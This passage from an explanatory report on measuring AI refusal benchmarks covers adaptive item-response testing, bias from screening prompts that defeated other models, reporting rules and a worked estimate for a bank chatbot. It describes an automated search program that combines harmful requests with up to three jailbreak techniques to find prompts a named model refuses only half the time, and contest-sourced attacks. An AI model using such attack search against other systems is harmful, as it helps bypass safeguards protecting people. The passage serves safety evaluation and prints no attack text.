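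They start with their pool of 875 harmful requests, nearly all taken from older benchmarks. A second list contains 397 jailbreak techniques, and a language model combines a request with up to three of them. The test then has three stages:

1. Nine open models answer 500 random combinations 40 times each, which takes 180,000 replies. Wang and colleagues keep the 293 combinations that at least one model refused between 20% and 80% of the time.
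2. An item response model with equal discrimination for every prompt places these prompts and the nine models on one scale, where $\theta$ is a model's tendency to refuse. A new model answers prompts whose difficulty is close to the current estimate of its $\theta$, and the estimate changes after each one.
3. If the new model is off the end of the scale, a search program makes new prompts for it. The program scores each attempt as $1-2|\hat p-0.5|$, where $\hat p$ is the share of replies that were refusals. The score is highest when the model refuses half the time, so the program learns which requests and techniques to combine. The nine original models then answer the new prompts, which fixes their difficulty on the old scale.

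The scale hardly depends on any one of the nine models. When Wang and colleagues left out each model in turn, the difficulty ranking of the prompts barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.992.

The test of new models was harder. On harmful requests, the original nine models ranged from −0.76 to 1.05. Three of the five new ones were above that range, so the program made about 50 extra prompts for each.

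| Model | θ from all 293 prompts | θ from the short adaptive test | θ from all 293 plus new prompts | θ from the short test plus new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 3.60 | 4.91 | 3.28 | 3.12 |
| phi-4 | 2.19 | 2.76 | 2.26 | 2.80 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 2.01 |

The extra prompts helped most with Falcon. The short test alone gave it a $\theta$ of 4.91, which implies a failure rate of 0.7% on a prompt of difficulty 0. Adding the extra prompts lowered the estimate to 3.28, which implies a failure rate of 3.6%, about five times as high.

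The extra prompts didn't produce a stable estimate for phi-4. Its last two estimates, 2.26 and 2.80, differ by about 11 times the larger of their reported standard errors. Those errors were calculated on the assumption that the scale fits, so the gap suggests that some prompts are easier or harder for phi-4 than the scale predicts. Wang and colleagues say their method covers a wider range of models without saturation, but all five new models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the method would work on the strongest commercial models.

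The method is good for ranking models that all score 99% on an ordinary benchmark. It can't estimate how often users get harmful help, because the program is designed to find prompts on which each model fails about half the time. Its coverage also depends on its sources. If a kind of fraud is missing from the 875 requests, searching through combinations of those requests and techniques is unlikely to find it.

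Adaptive tests can save a lot of money once someone has paid for the first stage. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that about ten adaptively chosen prompts are enough for several individual safety benchmarks, cutting the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. Shorter tests also expose fewer hidden prompts to the developer. But, like SoSBENCH's 300-prompt subset, a shortened benchmark inherits any gaps in the full one.

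Publishing the new prompts this search produces is especially risky because they work on a named model about half the time, so attackers could use them. Benchmark builders can publish the method and scores and share the prompts only with the model's developer and trusted evaluators.

### Prompts kept because they defeated other models

Many benchmark builders test a large pool of prompts on a few models and keep only the ones that got harmful replies. Jiang and colleagues did this for SoSBENCH, and Maple and colleagues used earlier unsafe replies to choose prompts for the October run. They do this because a prompt that every model refuses costs money to run and can't distinguish between the models.

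Screening raises the failure rate of later models too, because they tend to fail on the same requests. If $p_i$ is a new model's chance of complying with request $i$ and $s_i$ is the chance that the request survives screening, the expected failure rate on the surviving requests is

$$\bar p_{\text{kept}}=\bar p+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,s)}{\bar s}$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar s$ are averages over the whole pool. Screening does no harm to the estimate if $p$ and $s$ are unrelated, but builders screen precisely because they expect a relation.

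Suppose 90% of the requests in a pool are easy to refuse and 10% are hard. Three screening models each comply with 1% of the easy requests and 40% of the hard ones, independently, and the builders keep a request if at least one model complies. They keep about 10.5% of the pool, and about three quarters of those requests are hard. The table shows the results for two new models.

| New model | Failure rate on easy requests | Failure rate on hard requests | Failure rate on the whole pool | Failure rate on the kept requests |
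|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1% | 40% | 4.9% | 30.1% |
| D | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 15.2% |

The models are in the right order, and the gap between them has grown from 2 points to about 15, so a small test can detect it. But the measured failure rates are five to six times the rates for the pool, so it would be badly wrong to report that model C "fails 30% of the time."

The comparison can also be unfair to the models that did the screening. Each behaves exactly like model C, but the kept set includes every request on which it failed. If the builders reuse the replies from the screening, each screening model has a failure rate of 46.6%, compared with 30.1% for C. Collecting new replies would remove this difference if the failures vary randomly from one reply to the next, but not if each model always fails on the same requests.

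Builders could correct the estimate cheaply if they saved the rejected prompts. They would test each new model on a random few hundred of the rejects as well as on the kept set, then weight the two results by their shares of the pool. Model C would be expected to fail on 1.94% of the rejects, which gives

$$0.105\times 30.1\%+0.895\times 1.94\%\approx 4.9\%$$

This recovers the rate for the pool, though not for any population of users. It would also show whether a stronger model fails on requests that the weaker screening models couldn't answer.

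Competitions are another source of prompts selected for success. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from public contests in which people try to break models, and keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are useful for comparing the two models under the same attacks, but they are weak evidence of how often a typical request would succeed, because contestants have an incentive to submit whatever works.

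### Rules for reporting

A design can support a claim only if readers know what the design was. NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on this, AI 800-2, which it announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft divides its advice into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also covers automated tests and refers to the NIST draft.

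Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) examines the draft's reporting rules in detail. The draft attributes variation in results to models answering differently each time and to a "hypothetical sampling of test items". Because this sampling is only hypothetical, a tester can follow the rule with items that nobody sampled, so the report should also explain how the builders got the items. The draft also warns that the analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format.

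The Princeton researchers want testers to run each task several times and report the worst outcomes as well as the average. They point out that two systems with the same average score can need different fixes. Developers can repair a system that always fails on the same tasks, but unpredictable failures are harder to guard against. Their evidence comes from tests of AI agents' skills, but the argument applies equally to refusal.

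Yu and colleagues recommend that every safety benchmark list the risks it leaves out and the kind of use it assumes. They also recommend replacing "probability" with "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" when a score describes only the tested prompts. This wording change is easy and would prevent some misreadings. In their checklist, Bean and colleagues ask benchmark builders to choose items that represent the task and to report uncertainty when they compare models.

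Test results are harder to publish openly for harmful requests than for mathematics problems. The NIST draft suggests that testers consider publishing results for each item and, as an emerging practice, full transcripts. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent should stay private, but a tester can still publish a row for each request with its code number, topic, language, near-duplicate group and verdict. Other researchers could then change the weights and recalculate the interval without seeing any dangerous text, and an outside evaluator could check a random sample of the verdicts.

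### A worked statement for the bank

The bank can now test its chatbot on the 6,000 requests in the log that staff confirmed were forbidden. A simple random sample of 506 of these would probably include none about nerve agents, so the bank draws a separate sample for each topic.

| Topic | Requests on the list | Share of the list | Requests tested | Requests the chatbot complied with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
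| Scam messages | 5,400 | 90.0% | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| Malware | 594 | 9.9% | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Nerve agents | 6 | 0.1% | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The chatbot complied with 28 of the 506 requests, or 5.5%, but that figure gives malware far too much weight. Weighting each topic by its share of the list, as in post-stratification, gives 2.8%. The margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}\approx 1.5\text{ percentage points}$$

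where $W_h$ is a topic's share of the list, $n_h$ is the number of requests tested and $\hat p_h$ is the failure rate. The formula treats the list as endless, so the margin is slightly too wide.

The sample contains 23 near-copies of other sampled requests. Unlike AdvBench's near-duplicates, these came from customers, and each had the same chance of selection as any other request on its topic. The bank therefore keeps them and doesn't need to correct for them when making a claim about the list. A claim about future customers would have to account for the possibility that one person sent many of the copies.

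The bank could publish this statement without revealing a single message:

> The target population is every request for help with scam messages, malware or nerve agents that customers typed into the bank's chatbot, in English or Hausa, from January to June 2026. The sampling frame is a list of 6,000 such requests that a filter flagged and staff confirmed. A random check of other messages suggests that the filter missed between 2,400 and 9,100 more. The bank stratified the list by topic, drew 300 scam requests and 200 malware requests at random, and included all six nerve agent requests. It kept 23 near-duplicates because customers had sent them. It sent each request to the chatbot once, without a jailbreak and with the settings customers get, and two employees judged every reply against the bank's current policy. Weighted by each topic's share of the list, the failure rate was 2.8%, with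 a 95% interval from 1.3% to 4.3%. The interval does not account for judging errors or for requests missing from the list. The chatbot complied with two of the six nerve agent requests.

The bank wanted to claim that its chatbot would help with fewer than 5% of its customers' forbidden requests. The test supports that claim for the 6,000 requests on the list, but not for all the forbidden requests in the log, because the filter may have missed thousands that the chatbot handles worse. The two nerve-agent failures add only 0.03 percentage points to the average, but they are reason enough to repair the chatbot before customers use it again.
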